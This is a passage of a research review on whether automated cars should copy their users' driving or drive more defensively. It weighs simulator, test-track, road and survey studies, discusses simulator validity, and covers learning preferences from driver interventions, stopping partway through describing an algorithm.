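If nine participants preferred another style at least once, the other six gave their own style the top rating on all four tasks. Someone choosing at random among four styles would do that once in 256 tries, or somewhat more often with ties. So a large minority seem to have consistently liked their own driving, even though they didn't know it was theirs.

The average also depends on which styles were available. Because the researchers scaled the features across participants, the average participant scores about 0. The participants' own styles and the styles borrowed from other participants should both average about that. The scores of the two reference cars then determine what would happen if people chose at random:

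| Task | Aggressive car | Defensive car | Average choice if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.768 | −0.222 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.885 | 1.325 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −1.82 | 0.766 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −1.49 | 0.72 | −0.19 |

In task 1, the average choice was less defensive than the participants' own driving. But the car intended to be defensive scored as less defensive than the average participant, so a careful driver who wanted something more careful could find it only if the borrowed style happened to be more careful than their own. The task 1 result is therefore weak evidence of what people wanted. Task 3 is the best evidence for the main finding, because random choices would have moved the average towards aggressive driving, but people's choices moved it significantly towards defensive driving. In task 2, random choices would have produced a small defensive shift, so the styles on offer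 may explain part of the difference.

The p-value is probably also too low. The test treated about 60 preferences as separate observations, although they came from only 15 people. A cautious participant who picks the defensive car four times provides less evidence about drivers in general than four cautious participants who each pick it once. The two correlations have the same problem. The study can show that it is unsafe to assume people want a car to drive as they do, but it had too few participants to estimate how many people that assumption fails for.

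The correlation of .86 has another possible explanation. In the same sitting, participants judged both how much they liked a style and how similar it was to their own driving. Enjoying a ride may have led them to call it similar to their own driving.

### Evidence for a more careful car

The broadest survey evidence also suggests that people prefer a defensive style. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer 0 if cautious, 0.5 if moderate and 1 if aggressive, then averaged the scores over six questions. The average was 0.482 for people's own driving and 0.381 for the car. The gap was larger for women (0.470 for themselves and 0.336 for the car) than for men (0.497 and 0.439).

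This result may be compatible with the finding that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive, even though survey participants wanted a milder style than the one they thought they had. A correlation can be high even if everyone wants a little less aggression than they attribute to themselves, and with only four styles to choose from, a small difference may not have changed anyone's choice. However, the survey participants didn't experience any driving, so their answers may express a general unease about self-driving cars that would fade or grow during an actual ride.

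*Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, by Peng, Merat and colleagues, more carefully separated how much people liked a driving style from how similar it was to their own. The study used the Leeds driving simulator, which has a car cabin on a moving platform, so people can feel it brake and turn. In it, 24 people rode through villages and countryside with three driving styles. Two were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a neural network trained on human driving. Participants rated how comfortable each ride was on one day and how natural it was on another, about a week apart on average. The researchers defined "natural" as closest to the participant's own driving.

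The defensive recording was rated the most comfortable on both village and country roads, from straight stretches to the tightest bends. Its odds of a higher comfort rating were about four times those of the aggressive recording.

The 11 participants who scored highest on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences rated the aggressive and defensive recordings as about equally natural, but found the defensive one much more comfortable. So at least some people can recognise a style as similar to their own and still not enjoy it as passengers. This weakens the conclusion that people want the car to drive as they think they drive. Participants gave the two ratings on different days, which made them less likely to rate a ride as familiar just because it was pleasant.

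One weakness of the study is that each human style came from a single driver. The researchers chose recordings close to the middle of a defensive and an aggressive group, but participants may have reacted to those two drivers' habits rather than to the styles. Participants also never experienced their own driving as passengers.

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, did include a copy of each participant's driving. The 32 participants rode along a simulation of a German country road, again on a moving platform. They experienced the copy of their own driving, a passive style, a sporty style and a "rail" style that held the car in the middle of the lane. On a ten-point scale, the average comfort ratings were 8.4 for the passive style, 7.9 for rail, 7.1 for participants' own driving and 5.8 for sporty.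 Trust ratings followed the same order.

However, the simulator controlled the speed even when participants drove themselves, so only the steering was theirs. Half of them had never used a driving simulator, and the copy may have reproduced clumsy steering that they wouldn't have done in their own cars. The passive style's lead over their own driving is therefore hard to interpret. Its lead over the sporty style is more convincing because the same software steered both. Participants correctly identified their own driving 48 percent of the time, which is within the 33 to 54 percent range from the 2017 study.

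All these studies asked people to judge styles that someone else had chosen. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) instead let 14 people adjust a simulated car's driving on a screen in the cabin, after they had driven the same motorway themselves. With the settings people chose, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, stayed closer to the middle of its lane and left larger time gaps.

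The slower speed and larger gaps fit the other evidence well. The smoothness and lane position are less informative, because software can hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever settings the person picks. Everyone drove before adjusting the car, so practice or fatigue could have influenced the results. The researchers report no significance tests.

Shah and colleagues go further and say that how people want an automated car to drive is often inversely related to how they drive themselves. They represented each person's driving and preferred automated driving as two lists of features, and the cosine of the angle between the lists was mostly negative. But if the researchers scaled both kinds of drive together, a general shift toward slower, smoother rides would be enough to make the cosine negative. Suppose one driver scores +2 for speed and +2 for roughness when driving and −1 for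 both when riding, while another scores +1 for both and −2 for both. The cosine is −1 in each case, although the faster driver also chose the faster car. A negative cosine therefore doesn't show that aggressive drivers want especially timid cars.

### Evidence for a familiar style

*Should my car drive as I do?* (Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues, 2016) reports two simulator experiments that found more support for copying the user. The researchers first recorded how people overtook in three situations on a two-lane highway and sorted the recordings for each situation into four styles. The same people then returned, rode in an automated car and named the style they preferred. Most chose their own style or a similar one, though some chose a different one. Nobody liked the styles that combined small safety margins with high acceleration.

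Käthner and Griesche (2017), in *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, compared overtaking styles using best-worst scaling, in which people pick the best and worst of several options. Many participants liked their own style, but not all did, and not in every situation. The great majority preferred certain styles, which suggests that some ways of overtaking appeal to people regardless of how they overtake themselves.

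Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers counted preferences. Suppose a driver usually pulls out with a gap of 30 metres and would like the car to leave 35. With four broad styles, both gaps probably belong to the same style, so Griesche and colleagues would count this person as preferring their own style or a similar one. Basu and colleagues would count the same person as preferring a more defensive style, if one of their four styles came close to what the person wanted. Both findings could therefore be true of the same people.

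When a car copies a person's driving, the quality of the copy matters too. In *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?* (Käthner, 2017), participants overtook 25 times in each situation, and the researchers looked for a manoeuvre typical of each driver. A typical manoeuvre is less likely than a single recording to contain an odd mistake, so people may like it better. The researchers planned to invite the drivers back three months later, when they probably wouldn't recognise the manoeuvre.

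For *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire about aggressive behaviour to sort drivers into groups and invited only those at the aggressive and defensive ends. The 32 participants each rode in either an aggressive or a defensive simulated car through eight ordinary situations and four hazardous ones, and could take over at any time by pressing a button. Trust, acceptance and the number of takeovers all depended on the combination of the driver's style and the car's. Ma and Zhang concluded that a car can gain trust and acceptance by matching its user's style, which would in turn reduce unwanted takeovers.

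Each participant experienced only one kind of car, so none could say which they preferred. Ma and Zhang's effect also doesn't imply that aggressive drivers would choose the aggressive car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defensive drivers rate their trust in the defensive car at 6 and in the aggressive car at 3, while aggressive drivers rate them at 6 and 5. Matching affects trust here, because aggressive drivers trust the aggressive car more than defensive drivers do, but both groups still trust the defensive car more than the aggressive one.

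Chen, Huang and Zhang, in *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 204 people. Aggressive drivers trusted aggressive cars more than careful drivers did, but both groups trusted careful cars more than aggressive ones. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, likewise report that defensive and moderate drivers were more comfortable in a defensive car on a real motorway than more aggressive drivers were.

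Control may also explain the split. Ma and Zhang's participants could take over whenever they liked, while those in the 2017 study could only watch. If people want a more careful car because they can't correct its mistakes, giving them a button to correct it should make a faster style more acceptable. An experiment could test this by giving the same people the same ride with and without the button.

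Older people may be an exception to the usual preference for a car that drives more defensively than they do. Peng and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a copy of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. Some older drivers may drive slowly because they no longer trust their own reactions, which a self-driving car doesn't depend on.

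A fairly defensive style seems a better starting point for a new user than a copy of how they drive. The evidence against very aggressive styles is much stronger than the evidence against people's own styles, which many like well enough. A person's own driving is still useful evidence of how much aggression they will tolerate.

### What makes a style feel defensive or aggressive

Engineers have to choose the numbers that define styles like "defensive" and "sporty". Haselberger and colleagues took theirs from recordings of real drivers on country roads. They set the passive style near the careful end of the recorded range (the 15th percentile) and the sporty style near the other end (the 85th). Ma and Zhang took their values from earlier studies. The following table shows some of the settings, converted to metric units where necessary.

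| Setting | Passive or defensive | Sporty or aggressive | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sideways acceleration | 3.9 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | Haselberger and colleagues |
| Extra movement towards the inside of a bend, per m/s² of sideways acceleration | 4 cm | 14 cm | Haselberger and colleagues |
| Distance from lane centre, away from an oncoming vehicle | 22 cm | 1 cm | Haselberger and colleagues |
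| Average speed | 72 km/h | 84 km/h | Ma and Zhang |
| Braking towards an intersection | 1.1 m/s² | 2.2 m/s² | Ma and Zhang |
| Time to collision with the car ahead in one hazard | 4.5 s | 2.5 s | Ma and Zhang |

Passengers feel sideways acceleration as a push towards the door in a bend. It equals v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the radius of the bend, so limiting it also limits how fast the car can take a bend. In a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the passive style could go no faster than about 71 km/h and the sporty style about 86 km/h. Both styles had the same target speed on open road, but the sporty car went through the bends faster.

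Drivers also cut curves, which means moving towards the inside of a bend to make it less sharp. In the controller that Haselberger and colleagues built, the intended distance from the lane centre in a left-hand bend is

distance = gradient × sideways acceleration + fixed offset

At 3 m/s², the passive car aims for 0.042 × 3 − 0.09 = 0.04 metres left of the centre, and the sporty car for 0.141 × 3 + 0.135 = 0.56 metres. Oncoming traffic overrides these targets. When an oncoming vehicle is alongside, the passive car aims for 0.22 metres right of the centre and the sporty car for 0.01 metres. The sporty car therefore has to move further sideways as the other vehicle approaches, but still ends up closer to it.

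Passengers notice when a car starts to brake as well as how hard. With constant braking, a car travelling at 72 km/h takes about 180 metres to stop at the defensive rate in the table and about 93 metres at the aggressive rate. The aggressive car therefore starts braking about 87 metres later, and until it does, a passenger who sees the intersection coming can't tell whether the car has detected it. The braking-distance feature in the 2017 study captures this difference, which average speed over the whole ride would largely miss.

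Researchers usually specify how closely one car follows another as a time gap rather than a distance. The time gap is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. A gap of two seconds is 40 metres at 72 km/h and 61 metres at 110 km/h. Participants in a study by Shah and colleagues could set the time gap at which the car began to overtake, its sideways acceleration, and how far past the slower car it went before moving back in.

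People don't seem to weigh all aspects of driving style equally. Peng and colleagues saw little difference in lane position between their three styles but clear differences in speed, and they suggest that changes in speed had more influence on the ratings. They based this on inspecting graphs, not on a formal analysis. They also cite Bellem and colleagues, who recommended gentle acceleration without sudden changes. For lane changes, Bellem and colleagues recommended applying the strongest sideways acceleration early, so that passengers immediately feel what the car is doing.

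### How traffic, weather and trust change the choice

Basu and colleagues found that the difference between people's own and preferred styles depended significantly on the task (p = .0101), and took this to mean that preferences change with the situation. But the styles people could choose from also differed between tasks, as the reference cars' scores show, and this alone could have produced some of the effect.

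Haselberger and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting the same styles in every situation. Each participant met four oncoming trucks per ride, at the same places each time, and rated how relaxed they felt at set points along the road. Oncoming trucks made people significantly less relaxed in every style except the passive one, which moved furthest away from the trucks. Passengers' comfort thus depended on how the car responded to the truck. A feature for lane position alone would miss this, because it would treat keeping 22 centimetres to the right the same when a truck is approaching as on an empty road, where the car has no obvious reason to do so.

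Rain made the sporty style less comfortable. Its average rating dropped from 6.3 on a dry road to 5.3 in the rain, although the car kept to the same speeds. Passengers judged the same motion more harshly because the road was wet, which resembles the hot stove example in *Context Matters*. Passengers rated their own steering and the rail style slightly more relaxing in the rain, but those differences could have been due to chance. Participants had recorded a separate drive in the rain, and the researchers suggest that they steered more carefully in it.

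Regardless of rain or traffic, participants found the passive style the most relaxing on average, followed by the rail style, their own driving and the sporty style. Rain and traffic mostly changed how much people disliked a bad style. Other situations could have larger effects. The experiment had no busy junctions, for example, where a passenger who enjoys a passive car on a quiet country road may be exasperated if it never pulls out.

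Trust in the technology also seems to matter. In the survey by Craig and Nojoumian, people who distrusted self-driving cars wanted one that drove significantly less aggressively than they did. Among people who trusted them, the difference wasn't significant, and Craig and Nojoumian concluded that this group wants a car that drives as they do. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a real but smaller difference could also fail to reach significance in only part of the sample.

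*Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) also reports a link between trust and preferred style, using a simulator of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver stays responsible. Trust, the traffic situation and the car's current aggressiveness all helped predict what people wanted. Such links don't show whether trust makes people accept a faster style or a style they like makes them trust the car. If trust comes first, a style that suits someone in their first week may feel too slow a few months later, and the car would have to keep learning.

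### Selectable styles and speed limits

In production cars, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, usually lets drivers choose from a few following distances. These settings show what manufacturers offer but are weak evidence of what people prefer. A driver who always selects the longest of three gaps may want an even longer one, and a driver who never changes the setting may not know about it.

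Named profiles are convenient for people who don't want to adjust each setting. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their research group with three profiles: defensive, relaxed and sporty. Participants could change individual settings but often chose one of the profiles. Shah and colleagues recommend offering both. Since people often misjudge their own driving, letting them try each profile for a few minutes before choosing would probably work better than asking what kind of driver they are.

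A style that people like may also be illegal. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, the speed limit was 45 miles per hour. The defensive car averaged 45 and the aggressive car averaged 52, so the aggressive car was aggressive partly because it was speeding. If aggressive drivers accept such a car more readily, we can't tell from this experiment whether they would accept one that was assertive within the limit. Ma and Zhang warn that designers of an aggressive style have to consider safety.

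The same problem affects the other studies. In the survey by Craig and Nojoumian, the most aggressive answer about speed was driving more than 5 miles per hour over the limit. Basu and colleagues told participants to treat speed limits as they normally would, so a faithful copy of someone's driving could include their speeding. A program trained on such preferences cannot learn from them that speed counts in favour of a trajectory only up to the legal limit. Its designers have to impose the limit as a separate rule that the learned weights cannot override.

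## What changes between a screen, a moving simulator and a road

Most of the evidence about how people want to be driven comes from people who watched a projection screen, sat in a cabin on a moving platform or filled in a questionnaire, rather than riding on a road. Their answers are a good guide to what people want in real cars only if the things they couldn't see or feel would not have changed those answers.

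### Five levels of realism

The two-car task shows the road from above, so a viewer sees both cars and the gap between them at once, which no driver can do. But speed is only how fast a small shape moves across the screen, and a crash is two shapes overlapping. Such clips can show whether someone would rather pass or wait and roughly how much room they want, but not how hard they would like the car to brake.

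On a fixed screen with a driver's view, the car ahead looks much as it would through a windscreen, although people tend to underestimate speed and distance in virtual environments. They can see their own car start to brake, but they can't feel it. For *How the driver wants to be driven*, Scherer, Dettmann and colleagues put 40 people in a fixed simulator, half of them aged 25 to 45 and half over 65. In interviews about their comfort, 87.5 percent mentioned the distance to the car ahead and 77.5 percent mentioned braking. The simulator produced no braking forces, so they must have judged the braking by eye. A fixed screen can therefore measure when people want a car to brake, but it can hardly measure how sharply they want it to brake.

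A moving platform adds some of the missing forces, but only briefly. Exactly reproducing a car's braking from 50 to 10 km/h at 2 m/s² would take 5.6 seconds and about 31 metres of platform travel. One of the larger simulators, at Daimler, has a 12.5-metre rail. The software therefore reproduces the start of an acceleration, often at reduced strength, and fades out the sustained part. This lets people compare gentle and abrupt manoeuvres, but they still know that nothing can hit them.

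On a test track, the speeds and forces are real. Scherer and colleagues planned a second experiment there, with 20 people judging how an automated car braked to a halt and started again. But people on a closed track know that no stranger will pull out in front of them, so they may accept a smaller safety margin than they would want in traffic. A drive on a public road adds that risk and lasts long enough to show habits such as lane choice, although no two participants meet the same traffic.

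Leaving out one sensation can change which ride a passenger prefers, because the preference is a trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger gains 1 point for each second saved and loses 2 points for each extra m/s² of braking they feel, and that braking 1 m/s² harder saves 1.5 seconds. In a real car, the harder braking scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the passenger prefers the gentler ride. In front of a fixed screen, the passenger doesn't feel the braking, so the harder version scores 1.5 and they prefer it. A program trained on that answer would underestimate how much the passenger minds hard braking.

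### When a simulator counts as valid

Researchers distinguish two kinds of simulator validity. Physical validity is how closely a simulator reproduces the car and its surroundings, including the controls, the picture and the motion. Behavioural validity is how closely people's behaviour and experience in the simulator match those on the road.

Behavioural validity can be absolute or relative. Suppose people on a road give three ways of braking average comfort ratings of 6, 5 and 3. A simulator has absolute validity if people in it give the same average ratings. If they give 5, 4 and 2, it has only relative validity, because the differences between the ratings match but each rating is one point lower. Relative validity is enough to choose among the three ways of braking, but not to decide whether the best of them is comfortable enough to sell.

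A U.S. Department of Transportation project compared drivers' speeds in four simulators of differing realism and cost with speeds on real roads. Physically realistic simulators tended to give realistic speeds, but more physical realism didn't always bring more behavioural validity, since motion had little effect. At one simulated roundabout, drivers went almost 16 km/h faster in one simulator than in the others. In a demonstration recorded in that simulator, an effect of the equipment would look like a preference for speed.

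*Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development* (Wei, Becker and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of six simulators by Himmels and colleagues that found fewer differences than expected. In several situations, the less realistic simulators achieved absolute validity for how people perceived speed and distance. However, these studies concern drivers, and passengers may rely more on motion when judging comfort.

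### The same manoeuvres in a car and in a simulator

Few studies have checked whether judgements of automated driving carry over from a simulator to a car. Bellem and colleagues tested this for comfort in 2017. They showed 72 people two manoeuvres, each in six versions. In one, the car changed lanes to the left at 50 km/h to avoid a stationary vehicle. In the other, it slowed down from 50 km/h behind a car doing 10 km/h. The lane changes differed in how strong the sideways acceleration was, when it peaked and how evenly it was distributed. The braking manoeuvres differed in how early and how suddenly the brakes came on, and how quickly the car adapted to the one ahead.

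Twenty-eight of the participants experienced the manoeuvres in a real Mercedes that drove itself on a 280-metre test track. The other 44 used Daimler's simulator, which replayed the accelerations measured on the track. For half of them, the cabin sat across the rail, so the platform reproduced sideways acceleration at full strength but braking at only about 17 percent. For the other half, the cabin sat along the rail, and the platform reproduced 50 percent of the sideways acceleration and 60 percent of the braking. Everyone rated each version from 1 to 7 for how well it matched the comfortable automated driving they would like.

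With full-strength simulator motion, people rated lane changes as less comfortable than people on the track did (p = .005), although one would expect this setting to work best for lane changes. The differences between versions didn't match either, since a small increase in sideways acceleration lowered ratings sharply in the simulator but only mildly on the track. With weaker motion, neither the ratings nor the differences between versions departed significantly from those on the track, for either manoeuvre.

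Bellem and colleagues think the underestimation of speed may explain this. If a passenger believes the car is going slower than it is, a full-strength push feels too strong for that speed, and about half the push feels right. They took this explanation from earlier research and didn't test it. Their results count against a rival explanation, that the software modeling the car's motion is at fault, because they replayed measured accelerations and used no such software. Earlier studies of people driving through slalom courses had also found that reduced motion felt most realistic. So the right amount of motion depends partly on the picture, and a loss of force in a simulator doesn't translate directly into a loss of discomfort the way it did in the invented braking example.

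The favourable result has limits. Each person experienced only one setting, and with groups of 22 and 28, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Bellem and colleagues also chose all the versions from a range that people had earlier called comfortable, with a highest sideways acceleration of 2.68 m/s². The sporty style that Haselberger and colleagues tested on a moving platform allowed 5.7 m/s². In the Bellem study, every lane change also started at the same point, so that people would rate the movement and not the risk. The study therefore supports using a well-adjusted simulator to compare gentle manoeuvres, but it doesn't show whether people want the same safety margins in a simulator as on a road.

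Wei and colleagues had 22 professional test drivers try two steering aids, first in a car on a proving ground and then in a moving simulator. One aid steers the car back when it drifts towards a lane marking, and the other keeps it in the middle of the lane. The drivers' overall ratings for interaction, safety and performance didn't differ significantly between the car and the simulator.

Three of the detailed ratings differed between the simulator and the road. In the simulator, the aid against drifting seemed weaker and easier to override, and the lane-keeping aid seemed more consistent. Wei and colleagues suspect that the real road's sideways slope, which the simulation left out, made the real system behave differently on the left and the right. The three ratings still correlated between the two settings, which they take as evidence of relative validity.

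Drivers can, however, give similar overall ratings for different reasons. In the simulator, drivers' ratings of how far the car strayed over the lane marking accounted for 42 percent of the variation in their safety ratings for the aid against drifting, but in the real car they accounted for none. With 22 drivers and many such calculations, chance could explain part of this difference. Practice may also have affected what drivers noticed in the simulator, because they all used the real car first. Still, the difference points to a problem for learning a reward function, because a simulator can get the average rating right and still give the wrong weights.

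### Forty-two people on a German motorway

The study by Vasile and colleagues took place on a public motorway near Stuttgart and asked people to show how they would like to be driven, which simulator studies had mostly not done. The researchers recruited 59 Mercedes-Benz employees who didn't work on driver assistance, but lost the data from 17 of them because of traffic jams and equipment failures.

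The remaining 42 drove the first half of a 71-kilometre route as they normally would, unaware of the measuring equipment in the boot. On the way back, the researchers asked them to demonstrate the style they would want from an automated car that needed no supervision. Then they rode the same route as passengers in a second car, which was driven defensively. It obeyed every speed limit, never exceeded 130 km/h and kept a time gap of between one and two seconds.

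The researchers scored each drive from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive). The score is the average of four measures, which they first put on a common scale:

- the highest speed where there was no limit
- the typical time gap to the car ahead
- the share of time with a gap below one second
- the share of time above the speed limit

Participants' normal driving scored 0.38 on average and their demonstrations scored 0.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .27). The automated car scored 0.18.

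For 23 participants, the automated car's driving-style score was within 0.16 of their own, which the researchers counted as a similar style. The car drove more defensively than the other 19 did. On a scale from −3 to 3, the first group rated comfort at 2.26 and the second at 1.83. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would prefer a car more defensive than themselves. They found no relation between safety ratings and the difference in style.

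This is weaker evidence for copying the driver than it seems. The test treated 2,544 ratings from 42 people as independent observations, and the correlation between comfort and the difference in style was only 0.09. Nobody rode with a second automated style, so we can't tell whether the more aggressive drivers disliked this car because it was too defensive for them or because they are harder to please as passengers in any car.

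The comparison between the two manual drives matters more for learning from demonstrations. Asking people to drive the way they wanted to be driven changed almost nothing in the four measures, though it is an obvious remedy if people want to be driven differently from how they drive. They may have wanted their own style, been unable to suppress their habits, or been unable to judge from the driver's seat what would feel right to a passenger. In each case, a program that learned from the demonstrations would have learned roughly their everyday driving.

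After the ride, 26 participants named the automated car's style as one they would want, alone or along with others. All 23 drivers with a similar style could be among them, so we can be sure only that at least three people chose a style clearly more defensive than their own. This is weak evidence that people recognise a good style only when they experience it. It would have been better to drive each participant in a copy of their normal drive and a copy of their demonstration.

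The four measures may also have missed what people changed. Someone who demonstrated gentler braking would have received the same score as before. Yet people who wanted the automated style and people who didn't disagreed about how the car braked towards a slower car and which lanes it chose. The first group rated the comfort of the car's lane choices at 0.21 and the second at −1.21. When the car overtook on the right, which German law allows only under certain conditions, the second group felt much less safe. Most participants didn't know the rules, so some may have objected to a legal manoeuvre because they thought it was illegal.

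### When a person plays the automated car

The car in the motorway study was less automated than it appeared. No system had approval to drive unsupervised at motorway speeds, so a safety driver monitored ordinary assistance systems and took over when they reached their limits. The systems worked without intervention 76 percent of the time. Participants could see the driver, and the researchers asked them to ignore who was responsible for each movement.

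Other researchers use the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which they hide the driver, for example behind a curtain, and let passengers believe that the car drives itself. In a 2016 study by Yusof and colleagues, a person drove in several styles and passengers rated the comfort, pleasantness and safety of each ride. According to Vasile and colleagues, the passengers preferred a defensive style whether they themselves drove defensively or aggressively. The method also suits people whom researchers would hesitate to put in an experimental vehicle. In Delft, 27 people over 60 took such a ride on real roads and then discussed their comfort in interviews.

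A hidden driver gives passengers real forces and real traffic, but also human judgement. A person sees that a pedestrian is about to step out and eases off early, while an automated car might brake late or stop for no visible reason. Passengers then approve of driving that no existing system can produce. A person also can't repeat a ride exactly, so two passengers who rated the same style may have experienced different braking. Passengers who guess that a person is driving may rate the ride as human driving.

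A human driver also can't safely imitate some styles. *Driving Style* describes a vehicle programmed to pass junctions in two ways. The human-like version drove cautiously, while the machine-like version drove as if it already had information about approaching traffic. One rider said the car "just went" without stopping to check, though the rider knew that nothing was coming. To imitate this on a public road, a hidden driver would have to enter the junction without knowing whether anything was coming. Studying such behaviour requires a car that really drives itself, like the one in which Dillen varied the driving profile's settings to find out what makes passengers anxious.

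### Buttons, numbers and levers

Passengers have to report what they felt, however realistic the ride is. A questionnaire at the end is simple, but passengers must rely on memory and give one answer for a drive that may have had good and bad moments, so many researchers collect ratings during the ride.

*A comparison of two methodologies for subjective evaluation of comfort* (Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat, 2022) reports two experiments in Leeds, each with 24 people, that tested different ways of rating a car's behaviour. In the first, people pressed one button if the behaviour was "safe/natural/comfortable" and another if it wasn't. They responded to each beep and could also press at other times. In the second, they spoke a number from −5 to +5 after each beep, and rated comfort and naturalness separately.

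To compare the 11-point scale with the buttons, Peng and colleagues reduced the scale to two values and counted zero as negative. Both methods then gave mostly positive ratings for every style. People used only part of the scale, and their most common positive answers were 3 and 4. The researchers concluded that buttons can work about as well as the scale if people can press them often.

The data don't really support a judgment about the methods, because the experiments also differed in their roads, driving styles and questions. Reducing the scale to the percentage of positive ratings also discards how strong those ratings were. A style that always gets +1 and a style that always gets +5 both come out as 100 percent positive. In the second experiment, thrill-seekers rated the aggressive style as more natural than other participants did, while participants in general found the defensive style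 more comfortable. A single button for comfort and naturalness would not have separated these two results.

Scherer and colleagues instead gave participants a lever to press harder the less comfortable they felt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The lever gives a continuous record that researchers can line up with the car's speed. In one of their examples, from the ride with the hardest final braking, a passenger's discomfort peaked just as the car stopped.

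A lever can record only discomfort, and people may not use its whole range. Vasile and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people pressed a similar trigger fully or not at all. In a trial run, they also found that people sometimes needed up to a minute to judge a situation and corrected themselves while explaining. So they recorded when each person began to speak and let them take as long as they liked to give a rating. This method gives researchers people's reasons as well as their ratings. But participants chose most of the situations they rated, so talkative people contributed more data, and uneventful driving that everyone liked may have gone unmentioned.

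If a passenger presses a button two seconds after an uncomfortable lane change, a program that ignores the delay will attribute the discomfort to whatever the car is doing at the time of the press, which can distort the weights it learns.

### What each level is fit for

For *Guidelines for using high-level driving simulators in user studies*, Wang, Osvalder and Höstmad (2025) interviewed six simulator technicians and eight researchers. Thirteen of the 14 thought simulators were better for making comparisons than for measuring absolute values. The guidelines advise caution with acceleration and braking, large sideways manoeuvres, darkness, icy roads and distances between vehicles. Only one interviewee mentioned distances, but they matter here because following distance is a large part of what separates defensive from aggressive driving. The advice on braking seems too strict for short, gentle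 manoeuvres, where Bellem and colleagues found good agreement between a simulator and a real car.

| Level | Fit to test | Time and safety | Participants per experiment or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| View from above | Which manoeuvre people prefer, rough gaps | A few seconds per clip, no danger | 10 to 15 |
| Fixed screen | When to brake or overtake, which of several gaps people prefer | New scenes take long to build, some people feel sick | 15 to 40 |
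| Moving platform | Which short manoeuvres feel more comfortable | As above, and technicians must adjust the motion | 22 to 32 |
| Test track | How strongly to brake and steer | Minutes between manoeuvres, needs a closed road | 20 to 28 |
| Public road | Lane choice, long-term comfort and trust | Needs a safety driver, traffic can spoil the data | 42 of 59 usable |

In the studies described so far, lower costs haven't consistently meant more participants. Clips seen from above are by far the cheapest to show, yet researchers have typically shown them to 10 or 15 people, fewer than Vasile and colleagues drove along a motorway. Researchers have instead used the low cost to ask each person more questions. This helps test a learning method but shows little about how much drivers differ.

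Comparison queries become impractical as realism increases. On Bellem and colleagues' test track, about two and a half minutes passed between one braking manoeuvre and the next. Thirty comparisons would need 60 manoeuvres and take two and a half hours, and in each pair the passenger would have to compare the second manoeuvre with a memory of the first. On a public road, nobody can reproduce the same traffic for both manoeuvres. A practical compromise is to learn rough weights from clips and use the few real rides to correct them, especially the weights on braking and acceleration, which passengers can't feel through a screen.

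## Learning from what users do while the car drives

A driver who uses an assistance system gives feedback without answering any questions. If the car slows down too early for a village, for example, the driver presses the accelerator. Such an intervention, a press of a pedal or a change of the set speed while the car is driving itself, resembles an answer to a comparison query because the driver could have let the car carry on but chose something else.

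An intervention shows what someone dislikes about the car's driving, which a demonstration does not. Researchers can therefore use interventions without first finding out whether people want a car to drive the way they do.

### What drivers correct, and why

Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, recorded driver interventions on German roads. Seventeen people recruited within Porsche commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed while they steered. The system kept to the speed limit, slowed for bends and roundabouts, and followed the car ahead, but it didn't react to red lights or crossing traffic. After each intervention, the drivers recorded their reason on a smartphone in the car. They intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

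If each driver counts equally, 53.7 percent of the interventions expressed a personal preference. Another 27.7 percent dealt with traffic the system couldn't handle, and 12.3 percent corrected for wrong data, as when the system mistook a parked car for one it should follow. Accidental interventions made up 2.3 percent. A program that treated every intervention as a preference would be wrong almost half the time.

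Most of the preferences were for going faster. On straight roads, 85 percent of the preference interventions took the car or its set speed above the speed limit. The drivers also differed a great deal. Six drivers made more than 80 percent of the corrections that delayed braking for a lower limit, so a change that pleased those six would probably have annoyed the others.

Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (a rank correlation of −0.60). The correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since a driver may intervene out of dissatisfaction or become dissatisfied from having to intervene. Most drivers approved of the driving when they didn't intervene. Thirteen of the 17 agreed that they were satisfied at those times, three were neutral and one disagreed.

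### Why the car shouldn't copy the correction

Even when an intervention expresses a preference, the speed the driver produces is a poor guide to the speed they want. Drivers have to notice a problem before they can react, so the part of the drive they dislike begins before they touch the pedal. Then they tend to overcorrect.

One commuter pressed the accelerator four times while the car slowed for two successive speed limits. Afterwards, the driver explained they would have preferred later and smoother braking. A car that copied the recording would reproduce the four bursts of acceleration, not the smoother braking the driver wanted.

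Drivers could react earlier if they knew what the car was about to do. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), five students saw the car's predicted trajectory on a screen and intervened when it looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted. But an intervention could have any of these three reasons, and only the last is a matter of driving style.

### From a pedal press to a new speed profile

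Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, developed an algorithm that tries to infer what the driver wanted. It works with a speed profile, a list of the speeds the car aims for at each point on a known route. After each drive, the algorithm processes the pedal interventions in these steps:

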